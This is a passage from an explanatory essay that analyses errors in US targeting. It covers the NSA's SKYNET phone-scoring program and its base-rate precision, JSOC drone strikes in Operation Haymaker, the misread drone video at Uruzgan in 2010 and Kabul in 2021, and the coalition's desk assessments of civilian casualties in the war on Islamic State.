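The analysts also ran the software on all 55 million phones. Of the 500 with the highest scores, 21 were "tasked", meaning that the NSA already had them under surveillance. A random selection of 500 would have contained fewer than one on average, and the analysts concluded that they were "on the right track". The result is real evidence that the scores carried some information. But some of the phones taken from intelligence reports may already have been under surveillance, so the 21 may include phones the software was trained on. A tasked phone also didn't necessarily belong to a courier. The Intercept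 (2015) found that the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's own spy agency and someone described only as a "Sikh Extremist".

### Precision across 55 million phones

Even if the reported error rates were exactly right, they would not show how likely a marked phone was to be a courier's. That is the precision, which depends on three quantities:

precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

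*b* is the base rate, the share of all phones that belong to couriers; *d* is the detection rate, the share of couriers' phones that the software finds; and *f* is the false-positive rate. The top of the fraction represents correct marks, and the bottom represents all marks.

Nobody outside the NSA knows how many couriers there were. Suppose there were 1,000, each with one phone, and the software found half. It would correctly mark 500. At a false-positive rate of 0.18%, it would also mark about 99,000 other phones, so precision would be 500 out of 99,500, or about 0.5%. The better rate of 0.008% gives 4,400 false positives and a precision of about 10%. If there were only 100 couriers, the results would be much worse:

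| Couriers | False-positive rate | Correct marks | False marks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.18% | 500 | 99,000 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.008% | 500 | 4,400 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.18% | 50 | 99,000 | 0.05% |
| 100 | 0.008% | 50 | 4,400 | 1.1% |

If there were 1,000 couriers in the country, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.0009%, or one phone in 110,000, for half the marked phones to belong to couriers. These are counts of phones, and the number of people would be somewhat smaller because some people have more than one SIM.

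*Forecasting in the light of Big Data* (2017) points out that a false-positive rate of 0.008% would be exceptionally good for a spam filter, but spam is common and losing one genuine email does little harm. Even a low false-positive rate causes problems when software scores a whole population for something rare. This matters most in war, as when Israel later scored people in Gaza. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) gives a civilian example, in which screening air passengers in the European Union would wrongly flag about 500,000 people a year even at 99.9% accuracy.

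NSA analysts could start at the top of the ranking, where precision should be higher, and check each result against other intelligence rather than act on every phone above a threshold. The slides do not establish how many of the top 500 were couriers, so it is unknown how much higher the precision was.

### The journalist near the top

One slide shows that, among phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the highest score went to one the NSA thought was "probably" Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan's. Zaidan was Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. Some later accounts say he had the highest score in all of Pakistan, which the slide does not support.

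Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times and received his taped messages for broadcast. Reporting on militants took him to the places where they lived, and then back to the cities. A courier's phone could record much the same movements. Zaidan travelled for a different reason, but metadata does not record that. The courier-detection search did not follow chains of calls from known suspects, so he probably did not score highly just for having militants' numbers.

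The slide lists Zaidan as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood and, on the next line, as an Al Jazeera employee. He "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He already had a number on a US terrorism watch list, which suggests that the government suspected him before SKYNET scored his phone. The NSA declined to explain why. The software's result may therefore have seemed to confirm an earlier judgment, even though his reporting could have led to both.

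Files from bin Laden's compound support Zaidan's account. In 2010 bin Laden told his deputies to get Zaidan's questions for a documentary and not to involve themselves in how he ran it. Bin Laden also worried that the Americans might be tracking journalists, "especially Ahmad Zaydan", without their knowledge.

Zaidan objected to the label in The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015). He said that he had published every interview and lived openly in Islamabad, where officials could have come and questioned him. He feared the label could get him killed: "If you are Al Qaeda, it means they can eliminate you."

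### Did the scores lead to strikes?

In February 2016, an Ars Technica article by C. Grothoff and J.M. Porup linked SKYNET to American drone strikes. It opened with former NSA and CIA director Michael Hayden's remark that "we kill people based on metadata", and argued that many of those people may have been innocent. *Probabilistic mistakes kill (possibly many innocents)* (2016), a commentary on a University of Milan website, accepted the argument and called the result "appalling".

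Martin Robbins replied in The Guardian, questioning whether anyone had used SKYNET's output to choose targets, and how. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* also calls it unlikely that the program selected targets by itself, and more likely that its results were one of several sources that analysts and commanders considered.

The second NSA presentation supports Robbins. It includes a step in which a "human in the loop" evaluates and prioritises the travel reports, and instructions for analysts to look for travelling companions, shared handsets and people who were at the same meeting places. This is how an agency would develop leads. A courier is also often more useful alive, because following him may lead to the person who sent him, which is how the CIA found bin Laden.

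The critics' inference also does not fit the scale or timing of the CIA's campaign in Pakistan. The CIA estimated that it was killing hundreds of people a year there, so it cannot have been attacking anything like 99,000 phone users. The campaign was also past its peak by mid-2012, when the NSA was still calling SKYNET's results preliminary. A false positive in this test is a wrongly marked phone, so calculating deaths from false positives requires knowing how many marked phones led to strikes. No public document links a SKYNET score to a particular strike, but the NSA has not ruled out such a link and declined to answer The Intercept's questions about how it used the results.

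Using the scores as leads would not remove the danger. Just Security's article argues that doubt then enters at several points, where it is harder to see. Belonging to a suspect network does not by itself make someone a lawful target, and being a courier for one may not either. The article also warns that armed forces put far more money and analysis into finding targets than into confirming that people are civilians.

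### From the phone to the person

A strike also requires a location. American forces could get one from a drone-mounted device code-named GILGAMESH, which imitates a cell tower so that a phone connects to it. While the drone circles overhead, the device locates a phone or SIM card that analysts have linked to the target, as Schneier on Security's *Everything We Know About How the NSA Tracks People's Physical Location* explains. The device can locate the phone very accurately without showing who is holding it.

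emptywheel's *Death by Geolocation* (2014) quotes a former drone operator for the Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), which runs the US military's most secret raids and strikes, who told The Intercept that year, "We're not going after people – we're going after their phones." He said they did so in the hope that the right man was at the other end. Targets routinely exchanged SIM cards. SKYNET's analysts treated frequent swapping as suspicious, but swapping also makes it less certain that the suspect still has the SIM, and anyone he gives it to, such as a cousin, takes on the risk.

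Daniel Hale did this work in 2012 as an Air Force signals analyst at Bagram, Afghanistan. He later pleaded guilty to leaking secret documents and described the job in a letter to the judge, published in The Dissenter's *Daniel Hale Pens Letter For Judge*. His task was to locate handsets "believed to be in the possession of so-called enemy combatants". Once he found a phone, an imagery analyst and a drone crew watched whoever was there.

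In the first strike that Hale witnessed, missiles hit a whole group of armed men who were making tea around a campfire in Paktika province. The military had phone evidence about at most one of them, a man identified as a suspected Taliban member by the phone in his pocket. Hale wrote that the others came under suspicion because they were armed, of military age and with that man.

Months later, Hale's unit was tracking a suspected car-bomb maker near Jalalabad. A missile just missed the man's car, and when it stopped, a woman got out. Two daughters, aged five and three, were in the back, and the older one died of shrapnel wounds. Hale's superiors may well have been right about the driver, but they learned about his passengers only after firing. Hale wrote the letter before his sentencing and opposed the drone programme, so he had reasons to stress its failures. However, his account is specific,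 and he took part in the events he describes.

### Operation Haymaker

Haymaker was a JSOC campaign against al-Qaeda and the Taliban in the mountains of Kunar and Nuristan, in north-eastern Afghanistan. In October 2015, The Intercept published secret documents about the campaign, covering January 2012 to February 2013, in a series called the Drone Papers. Every mission targeted a particular individual, unlike the CIA's signature strikes. The Americans also had informants in the area, so phone data was only part of their evidence.

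Morgan's *How the war in Afghanistan revealed an evolving drone fleet's mettle* draws on interviews with people involved to describe how targets were found and followed. An informant's tip or an NSA intercept located the target. Aircraft then followed him, and crews "locked" his phone. By 2012 the newest cameras could show the colour of a man's vest, a limp or a phone in his hand, but not his face. If he entered a forest or a building, the team might have to start again. Video helped to keep track of a man but could not confirm that he was the intended target.

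The attack on Qari Munib, an alleged Taliban subcommander, shows how much could remain uncertain. A strike request dated 30 October 2012 required a match with signals intelligence, continuous video and visual identification within 24 hours. It rated confidence between nine and ten on a scale of one to ten. Days later, the team picked up a signal at a compound where Munib was known to sleep. Five men of military age were in the area. The team matched the signal to a man in a robe and white cap, and a drone killed that man.

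The military's summary recorded one "enemy killed in action" while confirmation that the dead man was Munib was still pending. NATO then announced that Afghan and coalition forces had killed Munib in a security operation several days after the drone strike. According to The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush*, either NATO described the strike inaccurately or the drone had killed someone else.

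### "Enemy killed in action"

In the documents, a "jackpot" is the death or capture of the intended target. Over the 14 months, air strikes killed 219 people and produced about 35 jackpots. If those 35 are among the 219, about 184 of the dead, or 84%, were not the intended targets.

In 27 air strikes during one five-month period in 2012, US forces killed 155 people whom they labelled enemies killed in action, and got 19 jackpots, or intended targets. It is unclear from the table whether the 155 include the jackpots. The share of the dead who were not the intended targets is 88% if they do and 89% if they do not. In 27 ground raids over the same months, the forces captured 61 people, 13 of them jackpots, and reportedly killed two.

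The military gave the air strikes a success rate of 70%, which is 19 jackpots divided by 27 strikes. The figures imply that at least eight strikes missed their intended target. A strike that killed its target and ten other people would count the same as one that killed only its target. Officers told Morgan that they tried to catch a target alone, for example when he left a meeting to urinate. They may sometimes have succeeded, but the strikes killed an average of nearly six people each.

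An anonymous intelligence source told The Intercept that a dead person was labelled EKIA, or enemy killed in action, unless evidence proved that the person was not a man of military age or was not a combatant. Hale described the same practice in his letter, but the two accounts may not be independent. The Intercept (2021) reported that government filings strongly implied it had received Hale's leaked documents, though it has not confirmed that he was its source. The special operations command in Afghanistan declined to comment on Haymaker because the campaign was still classified.

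The number of civilians killed could be almost anywhere between a handful and most of the dead. The figures do not show that it was nine in ten, because a Taliban commander's companions may be his bodyguards or fellow fighters. The source thought that most of the unnamed dead in Haymaker were probably groups of men or teenage boys. Some of them must have been fighters, given how many armed groups operated in those valleys. But the label does not show that any particular person was a fighter, since the military applied it when it had no evidence either way.

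Other evidence confirms that drones were killing civilians in Afghanistan, but does not establish how many Haymaker killed. Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties for the US military, found that drone strikes there were ten times more likely to kill civilians than strikes by conventional aircraft in the period he examined. American payment records for Kunar cover the deaths of 27 people in fiscal years 2011 to 2013, including at least four children, but do not link those deaths to Haymaker or even to air strikes. The military recorded 14 incidents with civilian casualties across all special operations in Afghanistan in the year to September 2012, a figure that the intelligence source considered far too low.

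The labelling also removes a chance to learn from mistakes. *The Problem with Unidentified Drone Victims*, on the blog emptywheel, argued that if the CIA kills people without identifying them, the NSA never finds out which of its suspects were journalists. A false positive like Zaidan could enter the records as a dead enemy and make the method look more accurate than it was.

Before 2011, American patrols in the Pech valley could sometimes reach the site of a strike within hours, photograph the dead and talk to relatives. By the end of 2012, American forces had one outpost left in the valley, and a year later they had none. After a strike in the Watapur area maimed and blinded a girl in September 2013, President Hamid Karzai sent a local cleric, Shahzada Shahid, to investigate. The US military acknowledged killing three civilians by mistake, but Shahid came back convinced that it had killed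 more.

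## Misread drone video: Uruzgan 2010 and Kabul 2021

The Haymaker crews used video to follow a man they had already found through his phone. In two other American strikes in Afghanistan, nobody had identified the people in the targeted vehicles. One strike hit a three-vehicle convoy in Uruzgan province in February 2010, and the other hit a car in Kabul in August 2021. Each time, analysts and commanders watched live drone video for hours, concluded that an enemy was about to attack American troops, and were wrong about everyone in the vehicles. The inquiry into the Kabul strike blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits an existing belief and explain away the rest. The Uruzgan records show that process minute by minute.

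### Three vehicles in Uruzgan

At about 3 a.m. on 21 February 2010, an American special forces team landed near the village of Khod with 30 Afghan soldiers and police to look for a Taliban bomb factory. The village was deserted, and the Taliban were calling fighters together by radio. The crew of an AC-130 gunship saw vehicles a few miles to the north, driving towards Khod in the dark.

*Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) contains the military's record of what the crews then said. Holder (2021) analyses it line by line in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* and points out that the only link between these vehicles and the Taliban messages was that they were in the same area. The team's air controller, who directed aircraft for the ground commander, nevertheless called the vehicles "bad" as soon as he heard of them, and added, "we're gonna have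 to work on trying to get enough to engage".

More than 30 civilians were in the vehicles. They included students returning to university, shopkeepers going to buy stock and people with medical appointments, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, part of an essay by the geographer Derek Gregory. They were Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban had persecuted, and had set out together before dawn because the road ran through Taliban territory. The Americans thought this precaution looked like the start of an attack. An army officer later said he and his colleagues could think of only one reason for 20 men to gather at 5 a.m., according to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*.

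A Predator drone crew in Nevada took over the watch. In Florida, video analysts called screeners watched the same video and sent the crew their observations by chat. The screeners could also message the special forces headquarters in Kandahar, but they had no direct line to the ground team, so the commander in Khod relied on the drone's pilot to pass on their judgments by radio.

| Local time | Event |
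|---|---|
| 04:54 | The gunship's crew reports that it is tracking three vehicles |
| 05:10 | The Predator crew begins watching |
| 05:36–05:38 | Screeners report one child, then two |
| 06:17 | The travellers stop to pray |
| 06:40 | The drone's camera operator notes that the vehicles are heading west |
| 07:10 | Screeners judge that the vehicles are leaving the area |
| 07:38–07:40 | The crew and the air controller settle on "adolescents" |
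| Soon after 08:00 | A military lawyer in Kandahar starts reviewing the case |
| 08:46 | Two helicopters attack and destroy all three vehicles |

### From "children" to "adolescents"

When a screener first reported a child, the camera operator swore and said he did not think "they have kids out at this hour". The pilot asked why the screener had not said "possible child", and added "possible" himself when he relayed the next message. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, which follows the army's investigation file closely, notes that the screeners' messages did not include "possible" when an intelligence sergeant later read them to investigators.

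Two hours later, the pilot reported 21 "military-age males", no women and two possible children. The air controller asked whether that meant teenagers or toddlers. The camera operator guessed, without consulting the screeners, that they were about 12 years old, and the pilot reported "potential adolescents". The screeners then agreed, and soon reduced the number to one. The controller remarked that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. As many as four of the travellers were younger than six.

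Small children suggest families on a journey, but the ground commander had worked with Afghan fighters as young as 12, so the new word, "adolescents", was compatible with a Taliban force. Brad Cowan, the military lawyer in Kandahar, drew a better inference from the same report. He reasoned that, with such poor video, anyone a screener could recognise as a child must be quite young.

The crew treated missing evidence in a similar way. When the camera operator noticed cold patches on men's chests in the infrared picture, the pilot said that Afghans wrapped weapons in their clothes to hide them. When people later got out of the vehicles with no visible rifles, the crew assumed they had left the rifles inside. The crew and the screeners reported three rifles during the morning, but the travellers had none.

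The crew also treated ordinary behaviour as evidence of a threat. Observant Muslims pray at dawn whether or not they are fighters, but one crew member said of the praying men, "this is their force", and another predicted "something nefarious". At 05:40 the screeners reported a man helping a child into a car. A minute later the pilot, who thought he had seen somebody thrown into the back of the truck, told the ground team that the travellers might be using human shields.

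### The doubts that never reached the ground commander

By 07:10 the vehicles had turned west, and the lead screener wrote that they seemed to be leaving the area. The crew's intelligence coordinator replied that they might be flanking (circling round to attack from the side). The screener answered that they were "too far away from blue [friendly] forces to be flanking". The pilot never passed this on. He told investigators that assuming a flanking move was the "most conservative call", because it kept the troops safe. That reasoning accounts only for mistakes that kill Americans.

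Several people in the command posts had the same video and much less information about what was happening in Khod. At the special forces headquarters in Kandahar, three senior officers slept through the night while a captain three weeks into the job monitored events. The ground commander requested helicopters as a precaution, but their crews received a report that troops were already in a fight. At Bagram, a colonel pressed for a strike because he believed the vehicles were getting closer to Khod. He had not looked at a map and had missed a symbol on the video that showed which way they were going.

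Cowan asked how far the vehicles were from the team, and a sergeant measured 12.8 km. Cowan saw nothing in the video that showed hostile intent and advised a show of force instead of an attack. His commander agreed to send helicopters to stop the vehicles and search them. But nobody told the ground commander about this plan. He had heard more intercepted messages and believed that the convoy was about to finish surrounding his men, so he authorised the strike while staff in Kandahar were still arranging the search.

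When the helicopters fired, the vehicles were well over twice as far from Khod as when the gunship's crew first saw them. Accounts of their distance from Khod at the time of the strike range from 12 to 21 km. Someone reported women in the wreckage within six minutes, and the first report of children came within 25 minutes.

American investigators counted 15 or 16 dead, all men, and 12 wounded, including a woman and three children. Elders from the travellers' villages counted 23 dead, including two boys, three-year-old Daoud and four-year-old Murtaza. The U.S. Forces-Afghanistan public summary, *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), gives the toll as "up to 23", which allows for the elders' count without accepting it.

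### What the army concluded

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the army's investigation, found that the drone crew had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was harmless. He also found that the command posts had failed to analyse the situation and that the ground commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), McHale called the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional".

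McHale found no breach of the law of war or the rules of engagement, though he thought the strike went against a 2009 order meant to reduce civilian deaths. He recommended better training and standard vocabulary, and wanted the military to drop the phrase "military-age male" because it implied that all adult men were fighters. General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, agreed. He reprimanded four officers, including senior leaders, and admonished two junior ones, but nobody faced a court-martial. The military paid about $4,800 to the family of each person killed and $2,900 to each survivor.

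Holder thinks McHale missed the main problem. The investigation condemned the pilot for playing down the reports of children but did not question the air controller's suggestion that the children might count as fighters. It even praised the controller as "the most mature voice on the radio". On Holder's reading, everyone was checking the conditions for a legal strike (weapons, adult men, a threatening movement) instead of trying to find out who the travellers were. The transcript supports this account of the crew and the controller, though Holder acknowledges that it is a single case. The account is less convincing as a criticism of the rules themselves, because people who had not already decided that the vehicles were hostile applied them sensibly. The gunship's crew held its fire because it could not confirm weapons, and Cowan used the same rules to argue against the strike.

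### An aid worker's errands in Kabul

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Afghanistan, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 American service members and at least 170 other people at Kabul airport. In the 36 hours before the American drone strike on 29 August, US commanders received more than 60 reports of further threats. They were told repeatedly that the next attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul.

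That morning, as many as six Reaper drones watched a compound that analysts associated with ISIS-K. When a white Corolla stopped there, a team in Qatar known as the strike cell began to follow it. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who had worked for 15 years for Nutrition and Education International, a Californian aid group, as Good Morning America reported. General Kenneth McKenzie, the regional commander, later described the day in a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021):

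| Local time | What the car and its occupants did | What the strike cell saw in it |
|---|---|---|
| 08:52 | Two men take a bag from a third at the watched compound | A possible link to the expected plot |
| 09:05–11:22 | The car collects another man with a bag and goes to the aid group's office; the men later unload bags and jugs | A match for a report, received at about this time, that an ISIS-K leader was dropping off supplies |
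| 12:11–15:47 | The car visits another office and returns to the aid group; men load the boot | Explosives |
| 16:11–16:39 | Ahmadi drops off three passengers, one at a time | A route that passed near the first compound again |
| 16:51 | He backs into a courtyard about 3 km from the airport, and a man walks up | An accomplice |
| 16:53 | A Hellfire missile hits the car | A fireball too big for the missile alone |

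The bag caught the analysts' attention because it was a computer bag like the airport bomber's. According to the investigation file quoted by Common Dreams, they decided that a package contained explosives partly because of its "careful handling and size", and that Ahmadi's "erratic route" was an attempt to avoid surveillance. But people also handle a laptop or a full water container carefully, and taking several passengers home makes for a winding route.

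The report about the ISIS-K leader seems to have been a coincidence. Dozens of warnings were arriving and the car was making stops all day, so at least one warning was likely to match a stop. Each match would have impressed analysts who already suspected the car, and McKenzie's account doesn't indicate that they counted the stops that matched no warning.

The car spent more than three and a half hours at the aid group's office. McKenzie said that "we now know" what the building was, which implies that the strike cell did not know at the time. The analysts would have learned more by identifying the building than by watching men carry things in and out for another hour.

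Ahmadi had parked in the courtyard of his family's home. The strike killed ten people, seven of them children. The dead were Ahmadi; his sons Zamir, 20, Faisal, 16, and Farzad, 10; his cousin Naser, 30; and Arwin, 7, Benyamin, 6, Malika and Somaya, both 3, and Hayat, 2. The Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC) published the names.

### "Righteous strike" to "tragic mistake"

The next day, the Pentagon said that the strike had "successfully hit the target" and that large secondary explosions indicated explosives in the car, according to a CNN transcript (2021). On 1 September General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, called it a "righteous strike". Ten days later, an official told NPR that Central Command still considered the car a legitimate target and questioned only whether the driver had acted willingly, Michigan Public reported.

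By then The New York Times had obtained security-camera footage from that day showing the containers the military thought held explosives being filled with water. Its reporters had also spoken to Ahmadi's relatives, who listed ten dead and said that he had applied to resettle in the United States as a refugee. The reporters had ground-level pictures and could talk to people who knew him, whereas the military had drone video but nobody in Kabul outside the airport. McKenzie acknowledged that his investigators had used some of the newspaper's work.

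On 17 September McKenzie withdrew the official account and apologised. He said the strike had killed as many as ten civilians, and Ahmadi and the others were unlikely to have had any link to ISIS-K. The fireball most probably came from a propane tank behind the car, although his analysts could not rule out a small amount of explosive.

The military had known much earlier that the strike had probably killed civilians. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023) describes how, in January 2023, The New York Times obtained 66 redacted pages of the Central Command investigation through a lawsuit. The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* reports that within three hours of the strike, analysts believed it had killed three children. A spokesman said that day that there were "no indications" of civilian deaths.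 He may have believed this, and about six hours after the strike Central Command acknowledged that civilians might have died, but it did not disclose the analysts' estimate. For more than two weeks, officials conceded that the strike might have killed innocent people but insisted that they had chosen the right target.

### The inspector general's verdict

Defence secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a second investigation by Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, who was outside the strike cell's chain of command. Said interviewed 29 people, including 22 who were directly involved in the strike. The full report is secret, but a one-page summary, the Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), attributes the deaths to "execution errors" combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. Said found that the participants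 had believed the threat was real and that nobody had broken the law of war.

Said told reporters that the original intelligence was probably sound, but that analysts had wrongly matched it to a particular house and then to a particular car. McKenzie had said in September that the first compound was definitely connected with ISIS-K, so the two generals may have disagreed about whether the surveillance started in the right place.

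The communication failure resembled the one at Uruzgan. Teams supporting the strike cell could add context only through a secure chat system, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*. Said also found evidence of a child in video recorded two minutes before the launch. He acknowledged in Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* that he had spent weeks with footage the strike cell had to judge within hours.

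Said recommended new procedures to counter confirmation bias, wider sharing of information during an operation, and a review of how teams check for civilians. To address the bias, he proposed attaching a "red team" to the strike team to challenge its conclusions (Military Times, 2021).

He left discipline to the chain of command. In December 2021 the Pentagon announced that two senior commanders had reviewed his report and recommended no action against anyone (Hadley, 2021, *No Accountability for Kabul Airstrike That Killed 10 Civilians, Pentagon Says*). One of them, McKenzie, had publicly taken full responsibility for the strike.

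### Who answers for an honest mistake

Said called the strike "an honest mistake", according to Stars and Stripes (2021). Criminal responsibility normally requires intent, recklessness or very serious negligence. He found none of these in any one person and blamed an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). The strike cell had just failed to prevent a bombing, and a real car bomb at the airport could have killed far more than ten people. An analyst who makes a reasonable judgment from bad information under that pressure does not commit a crime if the judgment turns out to be wrong.

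This is a persuasive reason not to prosecute over Kabul, but a weaker one for Uruzgan. The vehicles in Uruzgan were driving away, and the Americans could have stopped and searched them, although the ground commander did not know of the plan to do so because of poor communication.

Critics replied that someone can still be responsible for an honest mistake. One said in Dawn's *US watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike that killed 10* that "good military intentions are not enough". The Intercept (2021) argued that the evidence behind lethal strikes is often "razor thin". Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* objected to Said's advice not to generalise from a strike he called "very unique", because his own account raised doubts about the whole drone programme's methods. Said told reporters that his recommendations applied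 only to urgent defensive strikes in cities.

The two investigations are the critics' best evidence. In 2010 McHale described a team that disregarded signs of innocence, remote analysts whose doubts did not get through, and commanders who misunderstood what they were watching. Eleven years later Said found much the same. If each strike is treated as a unique accident, nobody has to answer for the process that produced it, even when that process fails twice in the same way. The army reprimanded officers after Uruzgan, but after Kabul nobody who ran the operation or designed its procedures was penalized. The Pentagon did adopt a broader reform plan in 2022.

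The New York Times' *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (December 2021) argued that such failures were part of a wider pattern. A Central Command spokesman responded that "mistakes do happen" even with the best technology and that the military tried to learn from them.

### Does it help to watch for longer?

McKenzie said that the Kabul strike was not rushed, because the team had followed the car for eight hours. But he also said that the team had lacked "the luxury of time" to establish a pattern of life, and that future strikes in Afghanistan would allow more time. In the first statement, he treated the hours of watching as a safeguard, but their value depends on how the observers interpret what they see.

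Probability theory makes this precise. The odds that someone is hostile, after an observer has seen a series of independent acts, are

odds afterwards = odds at the start × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × … × *L*ₙ

Each *L* is a likelihood ratio, the chance of seeing that act from an attacker divided by the chance of seeing it from a civilian. An act that is equally likely from both, such as praying at dawn, has a ratio of 1 and should leave the odds unchanged. Suppose a car has a 1% chance of being hostile, and an observer sees ten such acts but treats each as twice as likely from an attacker. The observer multiplies the odds by 1,024 and ends up about 91% sure the car is hostile, although the acts are not evidence either way. Another ten acts would make the observer almost certain. If the bias is consistent, watching longer increases confidence without improving accuracy.

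More time can still help if it brings a different kind of evidence. Several days of video might have shown that Ahmadi regularly drove to the same office, so that his stops no longer looked like preparation for an attack. The four hours at Uruzgan produced valuable evidence, because the vehicles drove away from the troops they were supposedly about to attack. The screeners and Cowan drew the right conclusion from that, Cowan in well under an hour, but the crew, who had watched for much longer, became more convinced that the vehicles were a threat.

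A fresh reviewer would therefore probably help more than giving the same team extra hours, which is the reasoning behind Said's red team. At Uruzgan, the Florida screeners did part of that job, but they could not speak to the ground commander, and the crew they disagreed with did not pass on their main objection. A red team would need direct contact with the commander and the authority to delay a strike until someone had answered its questions.

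## Counting civilians in the air war on Islamic State, 2014–2019

Senior officers investigated the strikes in Uruzgan and Kabul individually, but the war against Islamic State (ISIS) involved too many strikes for that. From August 2014, a US-led coalition bombed the group out of almost all its territory in Iraq and Syria. Airwars' *US-led Coalition in Iraq & Syria* lists nearly 35,000 strikes. The official count of civilian deaths comes from at least 2,866 routine desk assessments by the coalition.

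Remote strike cells, like the one that followed the car in Kabul, directed most of the bombing. Most strikes were "dynamic": a cell found and hit the target within minutes or hours. "Deliberate" strikes were planned for longer, usually with a computer estimate of civilian deaths. Both kinds required positive identification.

### How the coalition judged a report

The best public evidence of how the routine worked is a set of 1,311 confidential assessments that Azmat Khan obtained for The New York Times through freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints her two articles on them from December 2021. A case began when a strike crew noticed possible civilian casualties or, more often, when a monitoring group, a news outlet or someone on social media alleged them. It then went through up to five steps:

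1. Staff checked whether the report gave a specific place and a time within a 48-hour window.
2. They searched the strike logs for a coalition attack near that place and time.
3. If they found one, they reviewed the target file, drone and cockpit video, and the strike team's chat messages.
4. They ruled the report "credible" if a coalition strike had more likely than not harmed civilians, and otherwise "non-credible".
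5. For a credible report, they could recommend a full investigation.

CJTF-OIR's *Periodic Civilian Casualty Report* (2023), from the coalition's headquarters, sets the threshold for "credible" at a probability of more than 50%. It also lists "a lack of evidence" as a reason for ruling a report "not credible". The "not credible" label therefore covers both reports that the coalition disproved and reports that it could not check.

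The coalition found 216 of the 1,311 reports credible, about one in six. It closed about a quarter of the rejected cases because the report had too little detail, and more than half because the logs contained no matching strike or too many possible matches. So in at least three-quarters of the rejected cases, staff stopped before reviewing video.

In practice the threshold could also be higher than 50%. According to Raqqa Is Being Slaughtered Silently's *Civilian Casualties*, the American research organisation RAND studied the 2017 battle for Raqqa, the ISIS capital in Syria, and found that officials there wanted a "smoking gun" before they would investigate.

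### Where true reports were lost

The second step works only if the logs are right. In *The Uncounted*, Khan and Gopal (2017) found counterexamples to an Air Force captain's claim of "100 percent accountability of where all of our weapons are employed". Analysts called it unlikely that the coalition had hit a water plant in Qaiyara, south of Mosul, because the nearest logged strike was 600 metres away, but the coalition had published a video of a direct hit on the plant. In Tabqa, Syria, the coalition rejected a report because the nearest logged strike was more than a kilometre away, then accepted responsibility after Human Rights Watch sent researchers there.

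Staff could also search in the wrong place. In January 2017 social media posts described a strike on a funeral in west Mosul. An officer searched the logs for strikes near the closest cemetery, found none and closed the case. But the mourners had gathered at the dead man's house four days after his death, and a video posted with the reports showed the entrance to a house. Khan found that the strike had killed 11 people.

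Video led to another kind of error, because reviewers often treated footage without visible bodies as evidence that nobody had died. On 6 January 2017, a preplanned strike on a supposed ISIS headquarters in Mosul's Zerai neighbourhood killed 16 civilians. The coalition rejected the report of civilian deaths because the 82 seconds of footage taken afterwards showed no civilian casualties. The Pentagon accepted the deaths only in September 2020, after years of questions from Khan's newspaper. Rescuers often waited before approaching a bombed building because they feared a second strike, so a short video could end before anyone carried out a body.

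Roofs and awnings hid people before and after strikes. In June 2016 a strike on a man on a motorcycle near Mosul University killed five civilians, including a man at a fruit stand under a tarpaulin and another under the awning of an ice-cream shop. The military recorded only two injured civilians, both visible in the video before the strike.

Evidence gathered on the ground could reverse such rulings. On 20 March 2017 American forces bombed a school near Raqqa, believing that ISIS was using it. Displaced families were sheltering inside. According to RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022), the military had no video evidence of civilian deaths and declared the reports not credible. After Human Rights Watch interviewed survivors and named 40 people who had been killed, the military acknowledged civilian casualties.

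Investigators visited the site of a strike in only one of the 1,311 cases and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. Captain Bill Urban, a spokesman for U.S. Central Command, said they might be unable to do either in hostile territory. That was true of Mosul under ISIS, but less so after ISIS lost the city. American investigators had also inspected sites more often in earlier years. The Intercept (2020) reported on a study that found site inspections in 16% of the military investigations it reviewed.

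### The 2017 ground survey

Khan and Gopal spent 18 months investigating what the desk routine missed. They chose three places in northern Iraq that ISIS had recently lost: the small town of Shura, downtown Qaiyara, and Aden, a crowded neighbourhood in eastern Mosul. In each, they tried to visit every site that an air strike had hit during ISIS rule, whether or not anybody had reported deaths there. This let them calculate how often strikes killed civilians, which they could not have done from reported deaths alone.

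The investigators went street by street and used satellite images from before and after the strikes to make sure they missed nothing. They left out buildings damaged in ground fighting or demolished in revenge after ISIS left. At each site they interviewed witnesses, looked for bomb fragments and signs of ISIS, such as weapons and literature, and checked reported deaths with health officials, security forces or local administrators. They also mapped houses where ISIS members had lived, to work out what each strike had been aimed at.

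The survey covered 103 sites. Because Iraq's air force had also bombed the area, the reporters gave the coordinates to coalition analysts, who compared them with their logs:

| Sites counted | Sites | Sites with civilian deaths | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
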